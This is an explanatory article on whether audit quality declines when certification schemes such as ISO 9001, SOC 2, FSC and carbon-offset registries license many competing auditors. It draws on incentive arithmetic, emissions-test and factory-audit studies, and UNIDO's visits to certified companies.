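# What happens to audit quality when certification methods are licensed out at scale

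## What does it mean to license out a certification method?

Certification assures strangers that an organisation, product or system meets a written standard. An independent firm checks it against the standard and issues a certificate or report that others act on without repeating the check. Manufacturers hold certificates for quality management, software companies obtain reports on how they protect data, and farms and forest owners put certification labels on what they sell.

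Licensing out a certification method means letting independent firms audit under the standard owner's method or mark. The owner often does no auditing itself, and the firms usually compete with each other. The arrangement may rest on accreditation, a professional licence, a contract or a franchise. It lets a scheme grow much faster than one organisation could hire and train auditors, but it also makes everyone who trusts the mark depend on firms they did not choose and whose work they will probably never see. Whether audit quality stays the same as the number of firms grows is a difficult empirical question.

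### One certificate, from standard to buyer

Suppose a British valve maker wants a certificate to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. The scheme owner, the body that owns the standard, method or mark, is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO writes the standard but issues no certificates, and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. The valve maker, the client, hires a certifier to audit it. An accreditor, in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks and approves certifiers. A pump manufacturer that buys the valves because of the certificate is a relying party, and so is any insurer or regulator that acts on it without having seen the audit. Accreditors in different countries recognise one another's approvals, so a certificate issued in one country is accepted in others. Global ACI has run that arrangement since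 1 January 2026, when it replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026).

The client pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. UKAS's *Accreditation costs* gives the example of a certifier with a limited range of technical areas and two offices abroad, which would pay about £35,300 for the initial assessment, then about £24,450 a year for three years and £26,400 in the fourth, when UKAS reassesses it. The pump manufacturer pays neither of them, except perhaps through the price of the valves. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, calls the client's payment a "potential threat to impartiality" in a passage reproduced in *Good Practices* (2016), a guide from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. The client also chooses the certifier.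 ISO advises companies to evaluate several certifiers before picking one, and points out that accreditation is not compulsory. A certifier that fails its clients may therefore lose them to a rival, which is the main economic reason to expect leniency.

Each party in the chain sees less than the one before. The valve maker knows its own factory. The certifier's auditors see a sample of it over a short visit. The accreditor's assessors read files in the certifier's office and witness a few audits in person, six before accreditation and normally three a year afterwards in the UKAS example. UNIDO notes that auditors have been known to behave differently when an assessor is present. The pump manufacturer sees only a certificate. It can check in an international database whether the certificate is valid, but the database doesn't show how thorough the audits were. Even finding out who holds certificates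 can be hard. UNIDO's project teams, working in 14 developing countries, found reliable information almost impossible to obtain because some certifiers refused to name their clients, partly for fear that rivals would poach them.

### Four ways of letting others audit

ISO 9001 is an open standard with accredited certifiers, which is licensing only in a loose sense. A certifier doesn't need ISO's permission and may work without accreditation if its clients accept that, so ISO has no licence to withdraw when a certifier does bad work. Accreditors are responsible for discipline, but only of certifiers that have sought accreditation.

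For SOC 2, permission to use the method comes from the accounting profession. A SOC 2 report covers the controls with which a service company, often a supplier of online software, protects its customers' systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for these examinations, and firms of certified public accountants carry them out. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* explains that the institute can act against its own members but refers unlicensed firms to the state boards of accountancy. Other accountants examine some of a firm's work through peer review, which takes the place of an accreditor. The resulting report is an auditor's opinion and not strictly a certificate, though buyers often treat it as one. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the fuller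 "type 2" report includes a description of the auditor's tests and their results, so a relying party gets far more to read than the holder of an ISO certificate would show it. But the report goes only to parties who know enough about the system to understand it, so outsiders cannot easily collect and compare such reports.

Forest and organic labels work by a third method, in which the scheme owner or a government decides which certifiers may operate. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) owns a forest label, and a separate accreditor, Assurance Services International (ASI), approves and checks the certifiers. According to FSC's *Certification system*, FSC has no say in what certifiers charge, and ASI can suspend certifiers but not their clients, because it contracts only with certifiers. Forest management audit reports are public, which is unusual and makes this label easier to study than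 most.

In forest certification, part of what clients pay also goes to the scheme owner. Under FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2023), each certifier owes FSC a yearly sum based on its portfolio of clients, and Bureau Veritas includes FSC's fees in its prices, according to its *FSC® certification documents and standards*. The annual fee provides most of FSC's income, according to FSC's questions and answers on the subject, also titled *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)*. Some accreditors also charge by client numbers. IOAS (2026), which accredits certifiers of organic and other products, bases part of its charge on how many clients a certifier has approved, up to a cap of 600. A scheme owner or accreditor paid in this way earns more as certificates multiply, so strictness may reduce its income, although this does not show that either is lenient with certifiers. In organic farming and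 food, where the law defines "organic", public authorities approve the certifiers, but the client still pays. Soil Association (2026), for example, quotes a food business £1,120 for its application and first year.

In a franchise, a certifier lends its name to an independently owned firm, the franchisee, which audits under that name. IAS's *Control of Entities Operating on Behalf of Accredited Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2021), an accreditor's summary of the IAF rule on such firms, groups franchisees with agencies, representatives and sales offices, and requires the certifier to analyse the risks they bring. A franchise can be added to another form of licensing out, so an ISO 9001 certificate under a well-known foreign name may be the work of a local business with its own profits to protect. UNIDO found relatively poor results among the clients of such franchisees.

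### What makes an audit good

The usual definition of audit quality comes from accounting. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines it as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. For certification it makes sense to use the actual probability instead, since buyers who see only a certificate are poorly placed to assess it. Audit quality is then the chance that an audit finds a real breach, multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports what was found.

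Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients are in serious breach of the standard. If auditors find 80 per cent of the breaches and report 90 per cent of those they find, audit quality is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The auditors stop 72 of the 100 and let 28 through. Each of the 28 is a false pass, meaning a certificate or clean report for a client that does not meet the standard. Quality would halve to 0.36 if auditors found only 40 per cent of breaches, or if they still found 80 per cent but reported only 45 per cent of those. A relying party is equally badly off either way, but training or more time on site would help with the first problem and do little for the second, because the auditors already know about the breaches they fail to report.

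The same arithmetic shows that weaker clients can increase false passes even when audit quality doesn't change. If audit quality stays at 0.72 but a scheme grows by attracting weaker companies, so that 300 in 1,000 are in breach instead of 100, false passes rise from 28 to 84, and from 3 per cent of all certificates to nearly 11 per cent.

*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, presents DeAngelo's definition of audit quality alongside a later, rival one by DeFond and Zhang, in which a better audit gives "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". DeFond and Zhang's definition suits accounts, which can be more or less informative. DeAngelo's fits certification better because a certificate is mostly pass or fail.

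### Three kinds of decline

Even careful auditors produce some false passes because they examine only samples. Three processes can make false passes more common.

In certifier shopping, clients choose or change certifier to get an easier audit. This can lower average audit quality without any change in how auditors work. If one certifier has an audit quality of 0.8 and another has 0.4, and the clients in breach divide evenly between them, the scheme stops 60 per cent of breaches. If four in five of those clients go to the laxer firm, it stops 48 per cent.

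In checklist drift, auditors gradually shift from judging whether the system works to confirming that listed documents exist. The auditor may be honest and busy, and report every missing form, but will detect fewer real problems, because a company can have all its documents in order and still ship bad valves. UNIDO describes ISO and the IAF as trying to shift auditors, consultants and companies away from an "incorrect" focus on documentation. In SOC 2 work, the warning sign is that engagements for different clients have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes such engagements and classes them as failing professional standards.

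Rubber-stamping means issuing the certificate or report with little or no examination. Detection drops close to zero, and the certifier usually knows it. FSC (2026) reports that ASI suspended a certifier in December 2024 after finding evidence of "ghost audits". Checklist drift can turn into rubber-stamping, but the two call for different responses, because better instructions may help an auditor who has drifted but not one who never examined the client.

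### Measuring what outsiders cannot see

Most audit files are confidential, and breaches that an auditor missed aren't recorded in them. Researchers and accreditors therefore have to assess audit quality indirectly.

The most direct method is the back-check, a second, independent examination of a sample of audited clients. UNIDO, ISO and the IAF did something similar between 2009 and 2015, when trained assessors paid one-day visits to more than 1,600 holders of ISO 9001 certificates and graded up to 26 topics from 1 to 5. Typically 6 to 8 per cent of the organisations gave unsatisfactory results, and about 1 per cent raised serious doubts about whether the certificate was valid. These figures probably understate the problems. The sample was not random, because certifiers had to supply the names and clients had to agree to the visit, and UNIDO itself expected a favourable bias. The visits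 also did not repeat the full audit. Even a full back-check can mislead, since the second examiner also misses things and the client may have changed since the audit.

Inspecting the auditor's files is cheaper but has a narrower scope. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for auditors of listed companies. Aobdia, an accounting researcher, values its findings because they concern the auditor's work alone, whereas measures based on outcomes also reflect the quality of the client's own reporting. Inspection findings and outcomes can nevertheless give opposite impressions of audit quality. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) calls the accuracy of American audit opinions "extraordinarily high" at a time when PCAOB inspectors were finding deficiencies at a rate of 46 per cent. Both can be true, because an opinion can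 be right even when the file behind it is deficient. If only 3 companies in 100 misstate their accounts, an auditor who detects nothing will still be right about the other 97. A deficient file can also look sound until someone compares it with near-identical files from other engagements. The Journal of Accountancy therefore advises peer reviewers who suspect a problem to compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners.

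When audits produce numbers, the pattern of results can reveal manipulation. If the limit for a pollutant is 100 and dozens of factories report readings between 95 and 100 while almost none report 100 to 105, someone may be altering the figures. This method requires no access to the factories, but it doesn't work on certificates that record only pass or fail, and it misses auditors who invent readings well below the limit. It can also wrongly suggest manipulation, because a factory may have tuned its equipment to land just inside the limit. A back-check of the same factories can distinguish these cases.

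Another approach is to compare certifiers. An analysis of 564 of UNIDO's visits in ten countries found that the doubtful results clustered among the clients of a few certifiers, while every client visited from some others did well. This suggests that those few certifiers were less strict, but weak companies may have sought them out, or they may work in harder industries. The comparison is evidence of strictness only if the certifiers' clients are alike, and it can't detect a decline that all certifiers share.

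Measuring audit quality by later failures, such as product recalls, data breaches, restated accounts and lawsuits, has the advantage that these failures matter to relying parties. Rajgopal and colleagues hand-collected allegations against auditors from enforcement releases and class actions, and used them to study other measures of audit quality. Such records arrive late and cover only what came to light and seemed worth pursuing. A company can also fail after a good audit.

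The number of certificates is a poorer guide than any of these. In the example of 1,000 clients with 100 in breach, halving audit quality raises the number of certificates from 928 to 964, or about 4 per cent, which a good year for demand would hide completely. Counts of detected problems are ambiguous. For example, FSC interprets a decade of falling major nonconformities among its certifiers as sustained improvement, but ASI moved to a risk-based model of oversight over the same period, and changing where assessors look can change what they find. A scandal is vivid but doesn't show how common such failures are. The suspension over ghost audits shows that one certifier failed badly and that its accreditor noticed. Estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how many other certifiers ASI had examined as closely and found clean.

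## Why might competing auditors become lenient, and does the evidence bear it out?

A certifier that finds a serious breach can report it and risk losing the client, or pass the client and hope that nobody finds out. Licensing out makes leniency more tempting, because a certifier that shares a mark with many others keeps all the profit from pleasing a client but bears only part of the damage if its leniency discredits the mark, much as one bad outlet in a restaurant franchise hurts the whole chain. Studies of car inspections, factory audits and carbon offsets offer evidence on whether certifiers act on this incentive.

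### When leniency pays

For a certifier that thinks only of money, leniency towards a client in breach pays when

*pV > qD/N + bS*

The left side is the expected gain from leniency, where *p* is the chance that strictness would lose the client and *V* is the future profit from that client. On the right, *q* is the chance that the leniency becomes public, *D* is the damage this would do to the shared mark, and *N* is the number of licensees, who share the damage equally. In the last term, *b* is the chance that a back-check catches the false pass, and *S* is the penalty.

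Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *V* is $30,000, so leniency gains the certifier $6,000. Suppose also that *q* is 0.01 and *D* is $10 million, so the expected damage is $100,000. A sole owner that does all its own auditing bears the full $100,000 and stays strict. One of 50 licensees expects to lose only $2,000, so leniency leaves it $4,000 better off, while the other 49 bear the remaining $98,000. With these numbers, leniency becomes profitable once there are 17 licensees.

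If the scheme owner introduces back-checks that catch one false pass in ten, with a penalty of $100,000, the expected loss rises by $10,000 to $12,000, and strictness is again more profitable. This added loss doesn't shrink as the number of licensees grows, provided the owner keeps checking the same share of clients. With the same penalty, a chance of detection just above 6 per cent would keep a licensee strict however many others shared the mark.

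Growth can also raise *p*, because clients can leave more easily when they have more certifiers to choose from. If *p* doubled to 0.4 in the example with back-checks, the gain from leniency would rise to $12,000 and eliminate the margin.

The result also depends on licensees having equal shares of the clients. A licensee with 30 per cent of a scheme's clients would probably bear about 30 per cent of the damage, or $30,000 in expectation, and would have reason to stay strict even without back-checks. A scheme with three large certifiers and 47 tiny ones is therefore safer than one with 50 of equal size, at least for the large certifiers' clients. The formula leaves out honesty and professional pride, which presumably keep many auditors strict even when leniency would be more profitable.

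### Why a certifier might stay strict

DeAngelo, who defined audit quality, also gave the classic reason to expect large auditors to be strict. An auditor that knows a client's business can earn extra profit while the client stays, so the client can press for leniency by threatening to leave. But an auditor exposed for leniency may lose other clients too, so one with more clients has more to lose. Suppose exposure would drive away one in twenty of a certifier's other clients, each worth $30,000. With the same 1 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss from being lenient to one client is about $1,500 for a certifier with 100 clients and about $15,000 for one with 1,000. Only the larger certifier's expected loss exceeds the $6,000 it could gain.

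A large portfolio also makes an auditor less dependent on any one client's fees, according to testimony published by the American securities regulator, the SEC (2000). *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) treats this spread of fee income as central to auditors' private incentives for quality. Some research on company accounts fits this view. Work summarised in SciSpace's *Quality audit* found that companies whose auditors were outside the Big Six, then the largest accounting firms, raised reported income more through discretionary accruals (accounting entries that depend on managers' judgement). The difference may arise partly because cautious companies choose large auditors.

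DeAngelo's argument has a weak point in certification, because clients will leave a certifier exposed as lenient only if their own buyers stop accepting its certificates. If buyers ask for an ISO 9001 certificate and don't care who issued it, the certifier is unlikely to lose much business, and a reputation for leniency might even attract clients.

Where buyers care about audit quality, certifiers can compete by being strict. Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) describes two American markets where this seems to have happened. One is fire safety, where Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing building materials and electrical appliances in the 1890s. Insurers made cover conditional on UL-approved building materials, and they investigate fires for signs of wrongly certified products. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and it sent test results to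 outside councils for approval.

The kosher food market started from a much worse position. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40 per cent of the meat sold there as kosher was not. According to Lytton, certification of packaged food later became far more reliable as specialised agencies replaced individual rabbis whom food companies paid directly. The largest agency, the Orthodox Union, pays its inspectors fixed salaries and puts its own symbol on products instead of a generic "K". Five agencies hold more than 80 per cent of the American market. They watch one another because one agency's mistake over vanilla extract can make another agency's ice cream non-kosher. Observant consumers also report suspicious labels. Companies had less reason to cheat with packaged food than with meat, because the cost of an inspection is spread over thousands of packets.

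The available figures suggest few errors in kosher certification. The Orthodox Union certifies about half a million products a year, investigates about 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and acts on about 50. New York State inspected nearly 900 kosher food plants more than 3,700 times between 2005 and 2010 and found four violations. Lytton doesn't consider this evidence conclusive, and the Orthodox Union's count can include only problems that somebody noticed.

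Both cases are consistent with the formula. UL and the Orthodox Union put their own marks on products and oversee their own inspectors, so *N* is 1 for each, and most of the damage from a bad audit falls on the organisation responsible. Lytton's cases show that attentive buyers can raise *q*, and that certifiers who rely on one another's work have a reason to police it. Lytton also accepts that competition can lower standards, and cites a food safety auditor that rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a fatal salmonella outbreak.

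Strictness should be profitable, then, where relying parties notice which certifier issued a certificate and reject certificates from one that has failed them, and where that certifier has many clients to lose. Leniency should be profitable where buyers treat every certificate under the mark as equal, clients can switch easily and many small certifiers share the damage. But having many certifiers doesn't necessarily lead to misconduct. In the theoretical model in *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma draws an emotional response. A certifier that specialises in hospitals, for example, has fewer rivals able to take its clients, which lowers *p*.

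### Car inspections in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions, which creates a large market of small auditors applying someone else's standard. Motorists choose which garage to use. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete for tests by charging less. They earn far more from repairs, which can bring in over $2,200 a year from a single car at a gross margin of around 50 per cent. Failing a car puts that business at risk, because owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

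Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests, carried out at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each one, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the local area. Each additional neighbour was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, that is about one extra pass for every 80 failures. The first neighbour was associated with roughly three times the average increase, and the predicted pass rate kept rising up to the sixth.

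Areas with many garages may differ in other ways from areas with few, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at cases where competition should have had no effect. Some 442 facilities, run by organisations such as police departments, universities and utilities, tested only their own fleets and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

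A difference in the rules for older and newer cars allowed a sharper test. The inspection reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the stored codes. This also resets several readiness indicators, which show whether the car has since been driven far enough for the computer to detect problems. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing codes worked better on the older ones. Each additional neighbouring station raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on newer cars, which is hard to explain without manipulation.

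New facilities responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Each extra neighbour was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate at established facilities, and with a rise 0.22 points larger than that at facilities in their first year. Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead the race to the bottom. Their estimates support this only for crowded areas. New facilities without neighbours had a pass rate almost one point lower than established ones, so the estimates imply that new facilities were more lenient only when they had at least five neighbours. The result is still discouraging for a scheme that grows by admitting new certifiers to a crowded market.

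The total effect of local competition was modest. Bennett and colleagues estimate that it produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, equal to about 2 per cent of all failed tests. Earlier studies they cite from California, Mexico and New York estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of failing cars pass fraudulently. Those studies largely concerned an older tailpipe test that is easier to manipulate, but they suggest that much of the leniency had little to do with the number of rivals within two blocks. Motorists can drive further than that, so counting only close neighbours probably understates competition.

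Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not definitively prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. The study is also a limited guide to how certifiers would behave, because the garages' price was fixed, while certifiers can usually undercut one another. Price competition might relieve the pressure to be lenient, or it might lead certifiers to spend less time on each audit.

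### Who pays for a factory audit, and who carries it out

Clothing brands, toy companies and other buyers hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories comply with rules on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Every factory had at least two audits, so Short and colleagues could compare audits of the same factory under different conditions. They also allowed for the tendency of later audits to find fewer problems.

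| Condition | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or an agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8 per cent) |
| An auditor on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4 per cent) |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all male | Nearly 0.5 more |
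| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly due to chance |

The difference between payers fits the incentive argument, and it appeared even within a single auditing company. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, so bad factories volunteering to pay for their own audits probably don't explain the result. Buyers also nearly always decided which factories to audit, so a factory had less power over its auditor than an ISO 9001 client has. The 8 per cent difference may therefore understate the effect in markets where clients both choose and pay their auditors. An experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, changed who chose the auditor and who paid at the same time.

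Training made at least as much difference. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Experience at the company also increased the number of violations recorded, though each further year added less, while graduate degrees had no detectable effect. A scheme that expands quickly has to rely on newer auditors, so it could miss more breaches even if none of its certifiers wanted to be lenient. The formula doesn't capture this kind of decline, because it assumes the auditor already knows about the breach.

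Short and colleagues suggest two reasons why returning auditors recorded fewer violations. They may concentrate on the problems they found last time, or they may grow too friendly with the factory's managers. The data can't distinguish between these, because the study counted recorded violations and had no back-checks to show how many there really were. The study also covers only one company's audits, so it can't show what happens when certifiers compete.

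### Carbon offsets and the auditors' defence

A carbon credit is supposed to represent a reduction in emissions achieved by a project, for example by protecting a forest. According to Drilled, the project's developer hires an auditor from a registry's approved list and then sells the verified credits. Verra, the largest registry, is the scheme owner here, and the developer is the client.

Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, report that more than 80 per cent of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. To find out whether a few bad auditors were responsible, they examined 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice cultivation and cookstoves that were already known to have claimed too many credits. These projects had gone through 305 audits. In replies to critics, reproduced in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, Giles and Coglianese say that 21 of the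 33 auditors on Verra's approved list had taken part in at least one of these audits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) puts this at 64 per cent of the auditors still active in December 2024.

Verra, the registry, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked 95 projects out of 2,485 that they already knew to be bad. It attributes most of the problem validations, the audits that first approve a project, to four auditors. It also blames alleged fraud by the former head of a cookstove company, and says it suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. Giles and Coglianese answer that they never meant the sample to be representative and wanted only to know how widely the failures were spread.

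Both counts can be right, since 21 auditors may have worked on these projects while four did most of the problem validations. But the count of 21 is weak evidence that client payment caused the failures. The 33 auditors did 305 audits, or about nine each on average, so most of them would probably have appeared on the list regardless of who paid them. A better test would compare each auditor's bad approvals with the number of projects it audited, and include some auditors whom developers had neither chosen nor paid.

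The auditors' trade association, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, offers a different defence, that its members check whether a project follows the registry's rules, while the registry is responsible for whether the credits are sound. This argument has some force. If the rules allow a developer to exaggerate how much forest would otherwise have disappeared, a project can follow every rule and still claim too many credits. An auditor who approves it has not issued a false pass, because the fault lies in the standard. Verra acknowledges that its earlier forest methods needed updating. Giles and Coglianese reply that the market's promoters have nonetheless told buyers that auditors confirm the reductions are real.

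Verra also asks who else would pay for audits. It notes that its staff review every audit and that it introduced scorecards for auditors in 2024. In the formula, these measures should raise *b* and *S*. But Giles and Coglianese point out that Verra's fees depend on the number of credits claimed, which gives it a conflict of interest much like FSC's.

They also argue that much of the leniency is unconscious. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of whoever pays them, and carbon projects involve many uncertain judgements. Giles told Mongabay in *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025) that the aim was to criticise the system, not individual auditors. If they are right about the bias, heavier penalties may achieve less than the formula predicts, because an auditor who sincerely believes the client's figures has no reason to expect punishment.

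## What happened to ISO 9001 audits as certificates passed a million?

ISO 9001 auditors also have to interpret plenty of ambiguous evidence. Because the standard doesn't set requirements for any particular product, they have to decide whether a company manages its work in a way that should produce consistent products. That means judging whether senior managers set useful objectives, whether staff know their part in meeting them, and whether the company investigates complaints and removes the causes of faults. UNIDO notes that requirements such as "awareness" and "commitment" can't be reduced to a yes or no. In 2000 ISO revised the standard to give such requirements more weight alongside the older engineering controls.

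A certificate typically lasts three years. The certifier does a full audit at the start, shorter surveillance visits in between, and another full audit before renewal. Of 604 certified companies that answered a survey for UNIDO's *ISO 9001* (2012), 69 per cent had a surveillance visit once a year and 23 per cent every six months.

### From a British supplier list to a million certificates

Certification began as a way for buyers to choose suppliers. BS 5750, a British forerunner of ISO 9001, appeared in 1979. The Department of Trade and Industry promoted it to buyers in defence and other industries, and published a register of certified companies for them to consult. Many of the first certifiers were offshoots of inspection agencies, mostly in shipping. ISO published its international version in 1987, and by December 2009 more than a million organisations held certificates. At the end of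 2012 ISO counted at least 1,101,272 certificates in 184 countries, only 2 per cent more than a year earlier.

Growth was fastest in emerging economies. In the 12 South and South-East Asian countries that UNIDO studied, the combined number of certificates rose from about 5,500 in 2002 to about 68,600 in 2009. India's total rose from 2,247 to 37,493 and Vietnam's from 354 to 7,333.

ISO's count leaves out some certificates because it covers only certifiers whose accreditors belonged to the IAF, Global ACI's predecessor, according to UNIDO's *The ISO Survey*. People at UNIDO's workshops in Nepal thought the country had considerably more certificates than the 55 in the survey. National accreditors don't oversee all the certificates in their own countries. In Brazil, certifiers approved by the national accreditor issued about 12,000 of the more than 18,000 certificates, according to UNIDO (2016).

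Croft and Dougherty, two specialists in the standard whom UNIDO cites, wrote of "bad guys" entering the business in the late 1990s. UNIDO began visiting certified companies only in 2010, when the number of certificates had already passed a million. Its visits can show how good the certificates were by then, but not whether their quality had changed since the market was small.

### One day in each company

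For the Asian round, UNIDO trained 28 local consultants as assessors. Their five-day course included an examination and practice visits on which they compared grades with one another. They visited about 560 manufacturing and construction companies in the 12 countries. UNIDO later used the same method in China and Brazil.

A typical visit began with a briefing and a talk with the company's quality manager. The assessor then spent two and a half hours touring the site and asking employees about their work, had lunch with senior managers, and spent the afternoon on internal audits, complaints and the certifier's reports. UNIDO promised not to pass the results to the certifier or the accreditor, because it thought companies would otherwise refuse to take part.

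On the assessors' five-point scale, a 1 meant little or no evidence that the company met the requirement. A 2 meant that a full audit would probably find a nonconformity. A 3, the default, meant there was no reason to doubt the company. A 4 required clear evidence that the company met the intent of the standard, and assessors reserved 5 for companies that could serve as a benchmark.

On the last of the 26 topics, overall confidence in the company's use of ISO 9001, 6 per cent of the Asian companies received a 5, 43 per cent a 4 and 43 per cent a 3. The remaining 8 per cent were unsatisfactory, with 7 per cent receiving a 2 and 1 per cent a 1. UNIDO estimates that, at that rate, more than 5,000 companies across the region would be unsatisfactory.

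The true rate of false passes could be lower or higher than 8 per cent. Some of the problems behind a 2 might be too minor for a company to lose its certificate, and a 3 means only that an assessor saw nothing worrying in a day.

The figure also doesn't measure audit quality on its own, because it depends partly on how many applicants were in breach to begin with. If 300 of 1,000 applicants were in breach and auditors stopped 80 per cent of them, about 8 per cent of the resulting certificates would be false passes. If only 100 were in breach, the same 8 per cent would mean auditors had stopped just 22 per cent of them.

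The assessors also graded the certification process, giving it a low score of 1 or 2 at 14 per cent of the companies, compared with 8 per cent for the company's own system. Some companies were apparently well run despite a poor audit, which is another reason not to judge certifiers only by the condition of their clients.

### Who refused a visit

Only 46 per cent of the companies that UNIDO contacted accepted a visit. Most of the others said they were too busy or lacked resources. UNIDO thinks some were probably worried about what an assessor would find, but it doesn't assume this explains every refusal.

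The refusals could have a large effect on the result. If the companies that refused were as good as those that accepted, the unsatisfactory share would stay at 8 per cent. If they were twice as likely to be unsatisfactory, the share among all the companies contacted would be about 12 per cent, and if they were three times as likely, nearly 17 per cent.

Certifiers and accreditors filtered the sample before any company could refuse to take part. UNIDO asked all 56 of the IAF's member accreditors for help, and only 24 replied formally. One certifier said its client list existed only on paper at its overseas headquarters. Where certifiers wouldn't supply names, the project team looked for certified companies through trade associations, chambers of commerce and marketing material. Certifiers that expected embarrassing results had a reason not to help, so this filtering probably also made the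 results look better.

The study also tested whether a one-day visit could distinguish good certified suppliers from bad ones. UNIDO had asked large buyers which suppliers they considered good and which bad, and assessors visited 33 of the good ones but only eight of the bad. Buyers may have named fewer bad suppliers, but weak companies also have more reason to refuse a visit. The bad suppliers scored lower on a wide range of topics, which suggests that the visits detected real differences, but eight companies are too few to show how reliably they did so.

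Some of the clustering of poor results among a few certifiers may also be due to chance, because UNIDO's comparison included certifiers with as few as five clients visited. Even if every certifier's clients had the same 8 per cent chance of an unsatisfactory result, about two in three certifiers with five visits would have had a clean record. With 20 visits, about one in five would. The certifiers may still differ in quality, but a clean record from only a handful of visits is weak evidence of it.

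UNIDO also surveyed buyers, whose own audits were less reassuring. Of the 429 large buyers that responded, 43 per cent had audited certified suppliers themselves. Just over half of those were generally satisfied, while 35 per cent reported some areas of concern and 12 per cent reported major ones. The share of certified suppliers that were deficient could be lower than these figures suggest, because buyers may choose to audit the suppliers that worry them, and one bad supplier among many could be enough for a buyer to report concern. Also, only 17 per cent of the buyers contacted replied.

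Few buyers did anything that would punish a lenient certifier. Although 79 per cent used ISO 9001 when evaluating suppliers, only 30 per cent checked a certificate for an accreditor's logo. Only 7 per cent had ever complained to a certifier, and a quarter didn't know they could. This suggests that leniency is unlikely to become public, which means a low *q* in the formula for when leniency is profitable.

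The organisers also had a stake in the results, since ISO owns the standard and the IAF represented the accreditors whose work the visits tested. The UNIDO report still discusses the refusals and the unsatisfactory results at length. IAF's *Study into the value of ISO 9001*, a short summary of the same research, lists three key findings, all favourable.

### The Chinese round

UNIDO reports that the unsatisfactory share was typically 6 to 8 per cent across the Asian, Chinese and Brazilian rounds, so the Chinese result was probably close to the Asian one.

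State bodies ran the Chinese visits. UNIDO shared the cost and the work with the Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA), which regulates China's certifiers, with help from the national accreditor and local inspection offices. A company would presumably find it harder to refuse a visit backed by the regulator, so fewer weak companies may have avoided assessment. But the regulator was assessing a market it supervises, and companies expecting officials had good reason to prepare. CNCA told its assessors to make sure staff answered questions without help from consultants or certifiers, which would prevent some coaching during the visit but not beforehand.

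The Asian figure probably looks too good because weak companies could refuse to take part. A similar result in China does little to confirm it, since that result may be less affected by this bias but more affected by a different one.

### Good paperwork and weak follow-up

The grades for individual topics in the Asian round are more revealing than the overall result.

| Topic | Companies graded 1 or 2 |
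|---|---|
| The certificate describes the company's activities accurately | 2 per cent |
| The quality policy suits the company | 4 per cent |
| The quality manual reflects how the company works | 6 per cent |
| Management reviews are effective | 12 per cent |
| Internal audits are effective | 14 per cent |
| The company finds and removes the causes of faults | 17 per cent |
| The company keeps improving its system | 18 per cent |
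| The company works to prevent faults | 20 per cent |

Companies did best on requirements an auditor can check by reading a document, and worst on those where someone has to judge whether the company learns from its mistakes. Checklist drift would produce this pattern, because auditors who concentrate on documents give companies little reason to do more than write them. But preventing faults is also harder than writing a policy, so the same pattern could appear under strict auditors. Finding out whether the gap had widened would require results from earlier visits made in the same way.

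In a survey of 604 client companies, about half said that auditors had spent most of their time on procedures and records, and half said that they hadn't. Most also described auditors as keen to watch work in progress and talk to employees, and only 15 per cent agreed that surveillance visits dealt only with documents. It seems that many auditors both checked documents and observed work, so their audits were more than a formality, though they could still become one.

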